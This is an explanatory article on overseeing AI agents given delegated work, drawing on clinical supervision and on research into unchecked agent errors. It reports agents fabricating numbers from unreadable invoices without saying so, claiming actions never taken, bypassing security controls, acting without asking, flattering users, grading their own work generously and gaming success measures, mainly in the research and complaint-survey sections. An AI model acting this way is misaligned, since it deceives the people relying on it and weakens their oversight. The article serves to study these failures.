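# Oversight and feedback when work is delegated to AI agents, and what happens without them

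## What an oversight loop is, and what clinical supervision is

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task over several steps, making choices along the way and using tools such as web search, spreadsheets or payment software. Most agents now run on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned to write text and code from large amounts of text. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as LLMs using tools in a loop. The model picks an action, a tool returns a result, and the model uses that result to pick its next action.

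Companies and individuals give AI agents research, programming, bookkeeping and other work that employees used to do. Whoever delegates a task still has to say what they want, see what the agent does, judge it and correct mistakes. Hospitals and clinics faced the same problem long before AI agents existed, because they rely on trainee doctors, nursing assistants and newly qualified therapists. Over decades, they have developed definitions, written rules and a research literature for what they call clinical supervision.

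### Who delegates, and to whom

The delegator is the person or AI system that hands over a task and stays answerable for the result. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and delegates the parts to other agents. A subagent is an agent that receives its task from another agent. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent takes a user's question, plans the search, creates subagents that search in parallel, and combines their results. The user delegates to the lead agent, which in turn delegates to the subagents.

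In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating means passing on responsibility and authority as well as splitting a job into parts, so it raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

A finance manager with 400 supplier invoices to settle delegates them to an orchestrator with three subagents. The extraction subagent reads each invoice and enters the supplier, order number, amount and bank account in a table. The matching subagent compares each line with the company's purchase orders. The payment subagent drafts the payments and releases them. Until release, the manager can undo everything by deleting a line, matching it again or cancelling a draft. Once the money has left the account, she can only ask the supplier to send it back. Tomašev and colleagues tie the strictness of control to how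 reversible a task is, so drafting an email needs less control than executing a trade or deleting a database.

### The four parts of the loop

The oversight loop is the repeated cycle of stating an expectation, observing the work, judging it and correcting it. Engineers use the same kind of loop to keep machines steady, as Harold S. Black did in 1927 to stabilise vacuum-tube amplifiers. Lancaster University's *Feedback* describes how such a system returns its output to a comparator, compares it with the desired outcome and corrects any discrepancy. An amplifier does this automatically, but in delegated work someone has to carry out each step, and any step can be missed even when the others are done.

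Suppose the manager's only stated expectation is "process these invoices". She hasn't said what to do when an invoice has no matching order, or how large a difference between invoice and order is acceptable, so the subagents will have to decide, and they may decide differently. Anthropic had this problem with its early research system, whose lead agent gave subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. The company concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. A manager who never said what counts as a match also has no standard for checking the finished matches.

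Without observation, an agent's errors can go unnoticed. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 human workers with four agent set-ups on the same 16 work tasks. One task, close to the invoice case, was to copy data from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which the human workers found trivial. An agent that could not read the images filled in plausible numbers, produced the Excel file and did not mention the problem, even in its visible reasoning. If the extraction subagent did the same with 20 scanned invoices, the matching subagent would receive a tidy table of 400 lines. This is a silent error, which produces no signal when it occurs, so later steps build on it. The manager can find it only by comparing the table with some of the original invoices.

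Judging work takes more than observing it. Most of the agents in that study finished their tasks, yet their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than those of the human workers. A manager who watches a counter reach 400 of 400 can see that the run has finished, but not whether the work is correct. To judge that, she needs a standard. *Feedback in medical education* (Thrien, Fabry and colleagues, 2020) lists a written expectation, the performance of a comparison group, the learner's own earlier performance and the teacher's opinion as possible standards. The manager could likewise use the purchase orders, a sample of invoices that a clerk has entered by hand, last month's error rate, or her own experience. The choice matters because a run that repeats last month's mistakes will pass if the standard is last month's error rate.

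If the manager finds the 20 false amounts, she can then correct the work by entering the true amounts and cancelling the drafts. She can also correct the way of working by instructing the extraction subagent to set unreadable invoices aside for a person. If she corrects only the table, the next batch of scans will bring the same errors. If she does neither, the checking achieves nothing. Once the payments are released, she can only try to recover the money. In Anthropic's system as of June 2025, the lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they ran, so a correction had to wait for the next round.

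### Monitoring and feedback

Monitoring gives the delegator information about the work, while feedback gives the agent information about the work that can change what it does next. A log of all 400 extractions and a weekly count of mismatches are both monitoring. An example of feedback is a new line in the extraction subagent's instructions saying that a certain supplier prints the order number at the bottom of the page.

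Tomašev and colleagues define monitoring as "observing, measuring, and verifying" the state, progress and outcomes of a delegated task, which covers observation and much of judgement. A delegator can use monitoring for purposes other than feedback, such as stopping a run, moving the task to another agent, or deciding whom to trust next time. If the manager sees the extraction going wrong and gives the scans to a clerk, she has corrected the work without giving the agent feedback.

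Ramaprasad (1983), in *On the definition of feedback*, found no commonly accepted definition in management theory and proposed that feedback is information about the gap between an actual level and a reference level, which someone then uses to alter the gap. By that definition, a comment that changes nothing is not feedback. Thrien and colleagues adopt a less strict definition from medical education, by van de Ridder and colleagues, in which feedback is specific information about how a trainee's observed performance compares with a standard, "given with the intent to improve the trainee's performance". Intent may be enough with a trainee, who can remember the comment. Ramaprasad's definition fits agents better, because a comment left in a chat has no effect on an agent's later work if no later run loads it. The medical definition's requirement that performance be observed is still worth keeping,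 because a manager who writes "be more careful" without opening a single invoice gives an instruction but no information.

### Two senses of clinical supervision

Clinicians use the term "clinical supervision" for two rather different activities.

In one sense, clinical supervision means that a clinician oversees a less experienced colleague's work, or a task the clinician has delegated, while the other person is treating patients. Tomlinson (2015), in *Using clinical supervision to improve the quality and safety of patient care*, quotes a definition by Kilminster and colleagues that includes "monitoring, guidance and feedback" on a doctor's development in the context of patient care. This kind of supervisor can step in, and how closely to supervise is a decision to make for each task.

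In the other sense, clinical supervision is a regular, reflective conversation about the work of a nurse or therapist who is already qualified. *The content of meta‐supervision in a nursing educational context* reproduces Lyth's definition of it as a support mechanism for practising professionals, who share their experiences with another professional in a secure and confidential setting. Tomlinson describes one programme in which nurses met in groups of four or five for an hour and a half each week, with no evaluation and no management function. The supervisor in such a group mostly hears about the work rather than seeing it.

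A finding that weekly reflective groups help nurses cope is not evidence that checking a delegated task catches errors. The clinical oversight of trainees and delegated tasks is a closer parallel to the oversight of AI agents.

Brigid Proctor's model, a common way to describe the purpose of supervision, divides it into three functions. According to *Evaluation of an inter-professional training program for student clinical supervision in Australia*, Alfred Kadushin presented a three-part model for American social workers in 1976, and Proctor adapted it for British counsellors in 1987, after which it spread through the health services. The normative function is to make sure people keep to standards and policies, which includes assessing their performance. The formative function is teaching and professional development. The restorative function is to help clinicians make sense of the emotional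 content of their work and manage the stress it causes. For everyday use, the Australian project called these functions accountability, learning style and well-being. The functions overlap in practice, and Martin et al., in the *Journal of Practice Teaching & Learning*, advise treating the boundaries as fluid.

Evidence that supervision fulfils all three functions is limited. In *An evaluative study of clinical supervision*, nurses reported benefits in almost equal proportion across the functions, but these benefits were self-reported, and the study lists bias and overlap between the functions among its limitations.

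Clinicians also disagree about whether one person should perform all three functions. Milne argued that supervision without evaluation is just coaching or mentoring, while the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, keeps evaluation out of clinical supervision. Tomlinson, a general practitioner, draws on the literature and his own practice to argue for keeping the two separate. He reasons that a doctor who expects to be assessed shows strengths and hides the weaknesses that most need help.

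### The five rights of delegation

Nursing has the most explicit rules for handing over a single task. In the United States, the American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) issue them jointly as the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019). The core of the guidelines is a list of five "rights", meaning conditions to get right. In a typical case from the textbook chapter *Delegation & Supervision Introduction*, a registered nurse lets an assistant take the vital signs of stable patients while she watches a complex patient herself. The right-hand column below applies each condition to the invoices.

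| Right | In nursing | In the invoice batch |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The activity belongs to the job description or written policy of the person who takes it on | Company policy allows an agent to prepare payments of this kind |
| Circumstance | The patient is stable; if that changes, the nurse reassesses the delegation | Known suppliers, ordinary amounts; a changed bank account goes back to the manager |
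| Person | Nurse, employer and delegatee make sure that the delegatee has the skill | Someone has tested the extraction subagent on scans like these |
| Directions and communication | Specific instructions, including what data to collect and when to report; the delegatee asks questions, accepts the task and changes nothing without consulting the nurse | A brief with fields, tolerances and reporting times; no improvised matches |
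| Supervision and evaluation | The nurse monitors, stays available to intervene, follows up at the end and evaluates the outcome | The manager inspects the drafts before release and checks the payments afterwards |

Only the last two rows are part of the oversight loop. Directions set the expectation, and supervision and evaluation cover the loop's other three parts. The nurse considers task, circumstance and person earlier, when deciding whether to delegate.

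The delegating nurse stays accountable for the patient throughout. According to StatPearls' *Five Rights of Nursing Delegation* (2024), the delegator transfers responsibility and authority for completing a task but always keeps accountability for it. ANA and NCSBN also hold the person who accepts a task accountable for carrying it out correctly. An assistant can be held accountable because an employer can retrain her or permanently take the task away from her. Nobody can discipline the payment subagent in any comparable way, and if it pays the wrong account, the finance manager will have to explain the mistake to her director.

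Two further nursing rules fit agents badly. The first is that nurses may not delegate clinical reasoning, nursing judgement or critical decisions. An agent by definition makes choices, so a strict reading would leave it little to do. The manager can still follow the rule's intent by reserving the most important choices, such as whether to pay a disputed invoice. The second rule forbids a person who accepts a delegated task from delegating it to someone else, which is what an orchestrator does. Tomašev and colleagues instead propose a chain of liability. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B must verify C's work and is responsible to A for it. Their proposal relies on contracts and financial stakes between agents. In a finance office without these, the manager is responsible for the work of every agent in the chain.

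### How an agent differs from a trainee

The most obvious difference is speed. Wang and colleagues found that the agents they tested took 88.3 per cent less time than human workers on tasks that both completed. A supervisor beside a trainee can often speak up before a mistake is complete, but the manager cannot read invoices as fast as the subagent extracts them, so she has to decide in advance where the work will pause.

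A hospital's trainees also differ from one another, and one trainee's misunderstanding usually stays with that trainee. Agents are often copies of a single model running on the same instructions. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few underlying models makes failures correlate. Ten copies may misread the same invoice layout in the same way, and an eleventh may approve the result. Shared instructions also have a benefit, since one change to them reaches every copy at once. Even so, Anthropic found that its agents behaved differently from run to run with identical prompts, so one clean run does not guarantee that the next will be clean.

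An agent may fail at the easy part of a task even when it can do the hard part, so supervisors can't judge it by the rough rule they use for people. Wang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that got stuck finding the right files for a data-analysis task. After a person had gathered the files, the agent did the analysis correctly, and 68.7 per cent faster than the human worker alone. Newer models may well manage both the files and the scanned bills. A list of last year's weak spots may include some that are gone and miss some that are new, which is a reason to test each new model afresh.

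The most important difference for feedback is that a corrected trainee usually carries the correction to the next patient. LLMs as currently built do not readily support continual learning, as Tomašev and colleagues note. A correction lasts only while it stays in the text the model is working from, and the length of that text is limited. Anthropic's lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory at the start because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). The manager who wants next month's run to set unreadable scans aside must therefore put that rule in standing instructions, a memory file or an automatic check that the next run will load.

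Proctor's functions therefore carry over unequally. The normative function has a direct counterpart in checking payments against the company's rules, and the formative function has a partial one, which depends on storing what the correction was meant to teach. The restorative function has no clear counterpart. Clearing an agent's overfull working text may improve its output, but that is maintenance and has little in common with helping a midwife after a stillbirth. Tomlinson's case for separating support from assessment also applies poorly to agents, because it depends on doctors hiding weaknesses for fear of the consequences. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents fabricate results because training may have rewarded them for producing any output at all, and a gentler supervisor would not change that. The person who has to check the 400 invoices still needs restorative support because, unlike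 the subagents, that person gets tired.

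## What happens to delegated work that nobody checks

Skipping the checks saves time and often does no harm on a short task. On a long task, later steps build on earlier ones, so an uncorrected error can spoil much of what follows. Researchers have measured this in controlled tests, mostly on models from 2025 and 2026. Some found heavy losses, while others found that agents repaired many of their own errors or made very few.

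### The arithmetic of an unchecked chain

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. With p at 0.95 and 20 steps, that is about 36 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the task length H at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

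H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Setting s at one half gives the last column below.

| Success per step | Chance of 20 correct steps | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps until the chance drops below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 95 to 99 per cent looks like a small gain, but it lets the model handle tasks about five times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests understate progress.

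The formula applies to a chain, in which each step needs the result of the previous one, as with extraction, matching and payment for a single invoice. In a batch of 400 separate invoices, misreading one does not affect the next. If the extraction subagent reads 95 per cent of them correctly, the manager can expect about 380 correct lines and 20 wrong ones, and the chance of a flawless batch is practically nil.

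The formula also holds only if every step has the same chance of success, errors are independent and nobody corrects them. When errors cluster, more runs succeed than the formula predicts. For example, if one supplier's layout causes nearly all the misreadings, nearly every batch without that supplier will be free of them. If the error rate rises during the task, fewer runs succeed than the formula predicts.

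### When agents repair their own errors

Agents often correct their own mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 recordings of agents working in browsers, documents and spreadsheets in *When to Intervene?*. Two language models looked for errors, and three researchers checked every one they proposed, leaving 1,403 errors. The agents had corrected 725 of these without outside help, often within a few steps. In one recording, an agent searching for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar. It noticed the mistake at the next step and later reopened the airline's page to resume the search.

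If an agent errs on 5 per cent of steps but repairs half of those errors before later steps use them, its effective error rate is 2.5 per cent. The chance that all 20 steps in a task are correct then rises from 36 to 60 per cent.

The share of errors that agents repair varies. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 repaired 55 per cent of their errors in one set of browser and desktop tasks. In another set, of web tasks, an agent running on GPT-5 repaired only 33 per cent. The recordings of the web tasks contained no screenshots, so the reviewers may have missed some repairs.

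An agent can deliberately repair an error only if something reveals it. In 553 of the 725 repairs, the recording showed the agent recognising its mistake. A wrong page is easy to recognise, but an invented amount in a spreadsheet looks just like a real one. The reviewers also could not have counted errors that left no mark in the recording. Agents probably repair a smaller share of such errors than of visible ones.

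### How a silent error spreads

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) counted silent errors in a test where an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right meal or venue for each square. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs. In 393 of those, or 37 per cent, the grid held a wrong value that the system had confirmed as entered. The confirmation showed only that the system had stored the value. Pakhomov and colleagues don't offer this as an error rate for real use, because the rate depends on the difficulty of the test.

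They then tested how much a model relies on such messages when it takes over unfinished work. This time they used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications backed by a database. They stopped an agent just after it had changed some data, and either kept the change or undid it. Independently, they left either a success or a failure message in the agent's record. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the task.

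When the change was missing, the models completed 45 per cent of tasks with a true failure message and 28 per cent with a false success message. When the change was in place, they completed 49 per cent with a true success message and 38 per cent with a false failure message. Pakhomov and colleagues tested eight models from four companies, and six showed this pattern clearly. The messages also differed in detail, since only the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed.

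An agent that takes over work can check the actual state of that work, but these models often acted as if the record were correct. In the invoice batch, a log entry reading "duplicate payment cancelled" could mislead the payment subagent if the draft payment were still waiting for release.

### When errors lead to more errors

An error can also make further errors more likely, even in steps that do not depend on it. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

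All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell, so the models were making new mistakes increasingly often as well as carrying old ones forward.

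To test whether the growing length of the text explained the decline, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history was fully correct, and did worse when it contained more errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suspect it arises because training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more of them.

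Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. They were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors did not lower their accuracy.

Later work suggests that reasoning is only a partial remedy. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of task in mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with failed attempts at the problem already in the text. Performance fell most for smaller models, but it also fell somewhat for frontier models. Even when the failed attempt was labelled incorrect, the models generally went on to make structurally similar errors. One possible reason for the difference from Sinha and colleagues' results is that their models could ignore their old totals and focus on the new word, whereas models are more likely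 to reuse a failed solution to the same problem.

In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75 per cent of the wrong answers that models gave to multiple-choice questions repeated mistakes already present in the conversation. The researchers had picked those mistakes at random, so the models were not simply making the errors they would have made anyway. The models also became more confident after seeing an earlier answer, whether or not it was correct. Someone who uses an agent's confidence to decide what to check could therefore miss some of these errors.

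The evidence from ordinary agent tasks is less exact. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on their own mistakes. They estimate that this accounts for roughly 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33 per cent on WebShop, a shopping test, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

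One possible remedy is to remove old errors from the text the model reads. When Sinha and colleagues showed one model only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer. That works for a running total, but many tasks depend on information from much earlier. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), which examines small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail, points to another drawback. Clearing the text removes the explanation of the failure along with the bad example.

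Rewriting the record can also do harm if the error remains in the work itself. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped agents at 319 points where they had entered a wrong value in the grid. They then changed the record to show the agent entering the right value, but left the wrong one in the grid. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 took over and filled 44 per cent of the next squares correctly, compared with 50 per cent when the record was unchanged. In the invoice batch, the manager would have to correct the payment draft as well as the log.

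### Documents after 20 unchecked edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives a series of edits that nobody checks. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, from accounting and recipes to crystallography. The test starts from real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and adds files on the same topic that the model does not need.

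Every edit comes with an instruction to reverse it. In one accounting task, the model splits a ledger into files by expense category and then merges them again in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so a program can score the result without a person preparing a correct answer. The score depends on content, so it drops if a recipe's 200 grams of butter becomes 800 grams but stays the same if the amount is rewritten as 0.2 kilograms.

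Ten such round trips make 20 edits. Each edit uses a new session, so the model does not see its earlier answers. Errors can carry over only through the document, which the model receives in the next session as if it were correct.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, and all of them damaged the documents. The table shows the average score for six, where 100 means a perfectly preserved document. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

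| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

A short trial would have predicted these results poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same after two edits, but were almost 16 points apart after 20.

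In single runs, a model would return the document almost intact for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. These large losses made up about 80 per cent of all the damage, although the averages make the decline look slow and steady. The stronger models made small errors too, but their large losses came later and less often. A delegator who inspects two or three early edits, finds them clean and stops looking could easily miss a large loss in a later one.

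The simple formula can also be far off for large losses. GPT-5.4 had a large loss in the first round trip in 13.9 per cent of runs. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 78 per cent of runs would have had at least one by the end, but only 55 per cent did. This is probably because some documents are much harder for the model than others, so the losses are concentrated in those documents.

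Weaker models mostly did damage by deleting content, while the strongest mostly kept the content but altered it. That can make a strong model's errors harder to find. For example, counting the entries in a ledger will reveal that an agent dropped ten of them, but not that it changed ten amounts.

GPT-5.4 did worse with longer documents, ending at 91.4 points when they were 1,000 tokens long and 59.9 when they were 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its final score from the usual 71.5 to 77.8. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 edits, the damage slowed but did not stop, and GPT-5.4 finished below 60. Giving four GPT models tools to read and write files and run code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points. The models still rewrote many files by hand, and using the tools gave them more text to process.

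Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions against reading too much into these results. DELEGATE-52 is a stress test with limited human checking between steps. It asks for an edit and then its exact reversal ten times in a row, which few people do. The tool set-up was also simpler than in commercial products. The score measures how well a document survives the edits, not whether a user would be satisfied with the work.

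The newest model in the study, GPT-5.4, dates from March 2026, and later models may do better. *DocOps* (2026) offers some evidence on a newer model, GPT-5.5, but uses a different test, which measures whether an agent completes operations on documents. GPT-5.5 passed 72.5 per cent of the easiest tasks but only 23.7 per cent of the hardest. Other models' scores also dropped, and *DocOps* attributes this mainly to the difficulty of keeping track of a document's state over many dependent steps.

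### Where unchecked agents do well

Python code was the main exception in DELEGATE-52. Of the 19 models, 17 preserved it without meaningful loss over 20 edits, and Microsoft puts the average damage at under 1 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 98 points in 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on code and highly structured text than on ordinary prose. Laban and colleagues relate this to earlier findings that models perform best in fields where a program can verify the answer, so training can reward correct work. A delegator can't assume that an agent with a good record on code will handle an earnings statement equally well.

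An unchecked agent can also complete a long chain of simple steps if its error rate per step is low enough. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of additions a model could do in one turn while getting the final total right at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the pⁿ formula, GPT-5's result implies roughly one error in 10,000 steps. Addition is an easy case, because the steps are identical and the model has all the information it needs from the start.

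### Several agents, with and without a coordinator

When work goes to several agents, their results can be combined without anyone comparing or checking them first. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising the same models, with the same tools, prompts and overall computing budget. It covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test, with tests in finance, web research, office tasks, programming, command-line work and planning in the game Minecraft. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results predate the current generation of models.

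In the independent arrangement, several agents worked without contact, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised one, an orchestrator divided the task and checked the results. In the decentralised one, the agents debated one another. The hybrid arrangement combined an orchestrator with some direct exchange between agents.

| Arrangement | Success, all tests | Finance | Minecraft planning | Extra reasoning turns |
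|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 47% | 35% | 57% | – |
| Independent | 37% | 55% | 17% | 58% |
| Centralised | 46% | 63% | 28% | 285% |
| Decentralised | 48% | 61% | 33% | 263% |
| Hybrid | 45% | 60% | 35% | 515% |

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centrally coordinated ones 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the text the agents produced while working, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't measure how much more often the agents failed. Single agents already failed 53 per cent of the tasks, so no arrangement could have failed even twice as often. Independent agents failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as a single agent, and centrally coordinated agents failed about the same number as a single agent.

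The larger figure can't be a ratio of failure rates. If n agents each handle one part of a job and any single error spoils the whole, the job fails at most n times as often as one part does. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives this limit for independent agents, and Kim and colleagues used no more than four agents in their main comparison. In their statistical model, they also found no significant link between error amplification and success after accounting for coordination overhead and similar factors.

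Checking was also associated with fewer errors when several agents shared a task. Groups in which agents or an orchestrator reviewed the work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, and 31.4 per cent fewer in finance, where numbers are easy to cross-check. Independent agents made 4.6 per cent more factual errors than a single agent.

Fewer factual errors led to more completed tasks in some kinds of work but not in others. The financial analyses split naturally into parts that agents could research in parallel, such as regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations. The orchestrator's combined answer was right far more often than a single agent's. Even the independent agents beat the single agent on these analyses, so most of the gain came without any cross-checking.

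In the Minecraft test, every form of teamwork did worse than a single agent. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and made the wall. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary. All arrangements had the same computing budget, so the teams used some of it on messages while the single agent could use it on the task.

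Coordination also brought little benefit where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, the single agent solved 52 per cent of the problems, the centralised team 51 per cent and the independent agents 44 per cent. The programming and command-line results come from only 20 problems per combination, so small differences there mean little.

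These costs come from splitting up a task as well as from checking it. But a manager can check a finished table against the original invoices without first dividing the job among several agents. The later section on supervising many agents covers the failures specific to teams of agents.

### A weak model or a missing check

When unchecked work fails, the model may be too we, or a sound check might have saved the result, and it is often impossible to tell which from the outcome alone. For example, suppose an agent gets 95 per cent of its steps right, and a check after every step finds and repairs four errors out of five. The error rate falls to 1 per cent per step, so the chance of 20 correct steps is 82 per cent. An unchecked agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right has the same chance.

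To separate the effect of a weak model from the effect of missing checks, researchers have to change one and hold the other constant. DELEGATE-52 compares different models, all without checking. The final score rose from 14.7 with GPT-4o to 71.5 with GPT-5.4, which Laban and colleagues date 16 months later. Much of the damage in GPT-4o's documents therefore came from the model's weakness.

The same study cannot show how much damage oversight would prevent, because it has no comparison group with checked work. The best three models lost about 25 per cent, which is the damage a checker would have to find. Microsoft argues that verification loops, orchestration and specialised tools can reduce such losses in commercial systems, but does not say by how much.

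Kim and colleagues held the models constant and found that moving from independent agents to a central orchestrator raised success from 37 to 46 per cent. However, the orchestrator also planned and divided the work, so the gain cannot be attributed to checking alone. A single agent did just as well overall, which suggests that the orchestrator was partly making up for problems created by dividing the work.

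Pakhomov and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of correction. At the same 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value, they left the record intact and added a note that identified the mistake and gave the right value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then filled 66 per cent of the next squares correctly, compared with 51 per cent when a note of the same length in the same position contained no useful information. The models and the state of the grid were identical, so the 15-percentage-point difference came from the correction.

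Part of that gain may come from copying the corrected value, since the mistaken square usually counted towards the score. Copying can't explain all of it, because the same value lowered the score when the record falsely showed it as already entered. Pakhomov and colleagues also supplied a correction that was certain to be right, whereas a real delegator has to find the correction first.

The software around the model also affects the quality of the work. In *DocOps*, several open-source models did substantially better when they worked through an agent program called Terminus-2 than when they used document tools directly. A model that produces a bad result may therefore do better with different software. Correction also has limits, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 left about a third of the squares wrong even with an accurate note. Most of their runs used all 24 allowed steps, so some of those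 squares may have needed more steps rather than a better model.

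## How late delegators discover failures in real use

In the tests above, researchers knew the correct result and could look for every departure from it. People who delegate real work usually don't know the correct result in advance, and often delegate to avoid going through the work line by line. They learn of a failure only if something draws their attention to it.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what users complain about when they delegate to agents, and how easy users find it to notice each kind of failure. They looked for cases in which an agent didn't carry out a task the way the user expected. An agent can fail this way and still produce the right result, for example by editing files the user had told it to leave alone. Merely being unable to solve a programming problem doesn't count.

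### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They built a first list of failure categories from 120 posts. They then used the language model GPT-5.1 to search larger samples for failures missing from the list, which added six categories. The final list, called MANDATE after the initials of its seven groups, has 23 categories.

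GPT-5.1 also sorted the whole collection. It found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 posts, because one post can describe several. The table gives each category's rounded share of those instances.

| Group | Share | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%); costing far more than the task warrants (9.1%); stopping before the task is done (4.5%) |
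| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%); departing from the agreed plan (11.5%); planning work nobody asked for (1.8%); keeping to a plan after circumstances change (0.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions never taken (10.3%); misstating what exists or its condition (3.2%); misstating which tools are available (3.1%); giving a false reference (0.8%) |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%); taking consequential steps without asking (4.2%); bypassing a security control (1.3%); asking needlessly (1.2%); acting outside the assigned role (0.8%); creating unneeded subagents or giving them too much access (0.6%) |
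| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding surer than the evidence allows (3.6%); agreeing with the user against the evidence (1.4%); flattery or excessive apology (1.3%); grading its own work too generously (0.5%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing data to people or tools that should not have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Meeting the measure of success without doing what the user wanted |

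A user can discover some of these failures much sooner than others. If an agent runs without making progress, anyone who looks at the screen can see that no result has arrived. If it reports an action it never took, the user sees what looks like a finished job. One Reddit user found out only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. Like the supervisor of a reflective nursing group, a delegator who reads only the agent's summary learns about the work without seeing it.

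### Why shares of complaints are not failure rates

The 15.4 per cent for running on without progress is a share of complaints. The share of tasks in which agents get stuck can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many tasks these users delegated. Dividing the 4,367 posts by the 163,487 in the full collection gives 2.7 per cent, but that isn't a failure rate either, since the collection also includes success stories, promotions and general grumbling.

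Complaints also depend on what users notice and choose to post about. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks, get stuck in 20 and falsely report an action in 50. If users post about 15 of the stuck runs but only 5 of the false reports, getting stuck will look three times as common as false reporting, although it happened less than half as often.

The automatic sorting also missed some failures. Two of the researchers labelled 95 posts by hand and compared their labels with GPT-5.1's. When the model reported a failure, it was right about 95 per cent of the time, but it found only about 66 per cent of the failures the researchers found. It had already flagged 70 of the 95 posts, so the comparison gives little information about the failures it missed in posts it did not flag.

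Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31 to 21 per cent of complaints, while the share for termination and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions, so users give them larger tasks, in which wasted time and money matter more. But the shares add up to 100 per cent, so a fall in one group raises the others even if agents waste no more than before.

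### What users remember

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who regularly used agents. Each participant considered five of the 23 categories and read a short scenario for each. GPT-5.1 wrote these scenarios from real posts, and the researchers reviewed them. In one, an agent was processing customer refunds when the payment system started rejecting its requests. The agent kept recording refunds without paying anyone, and the user discovered this in a routine audit.

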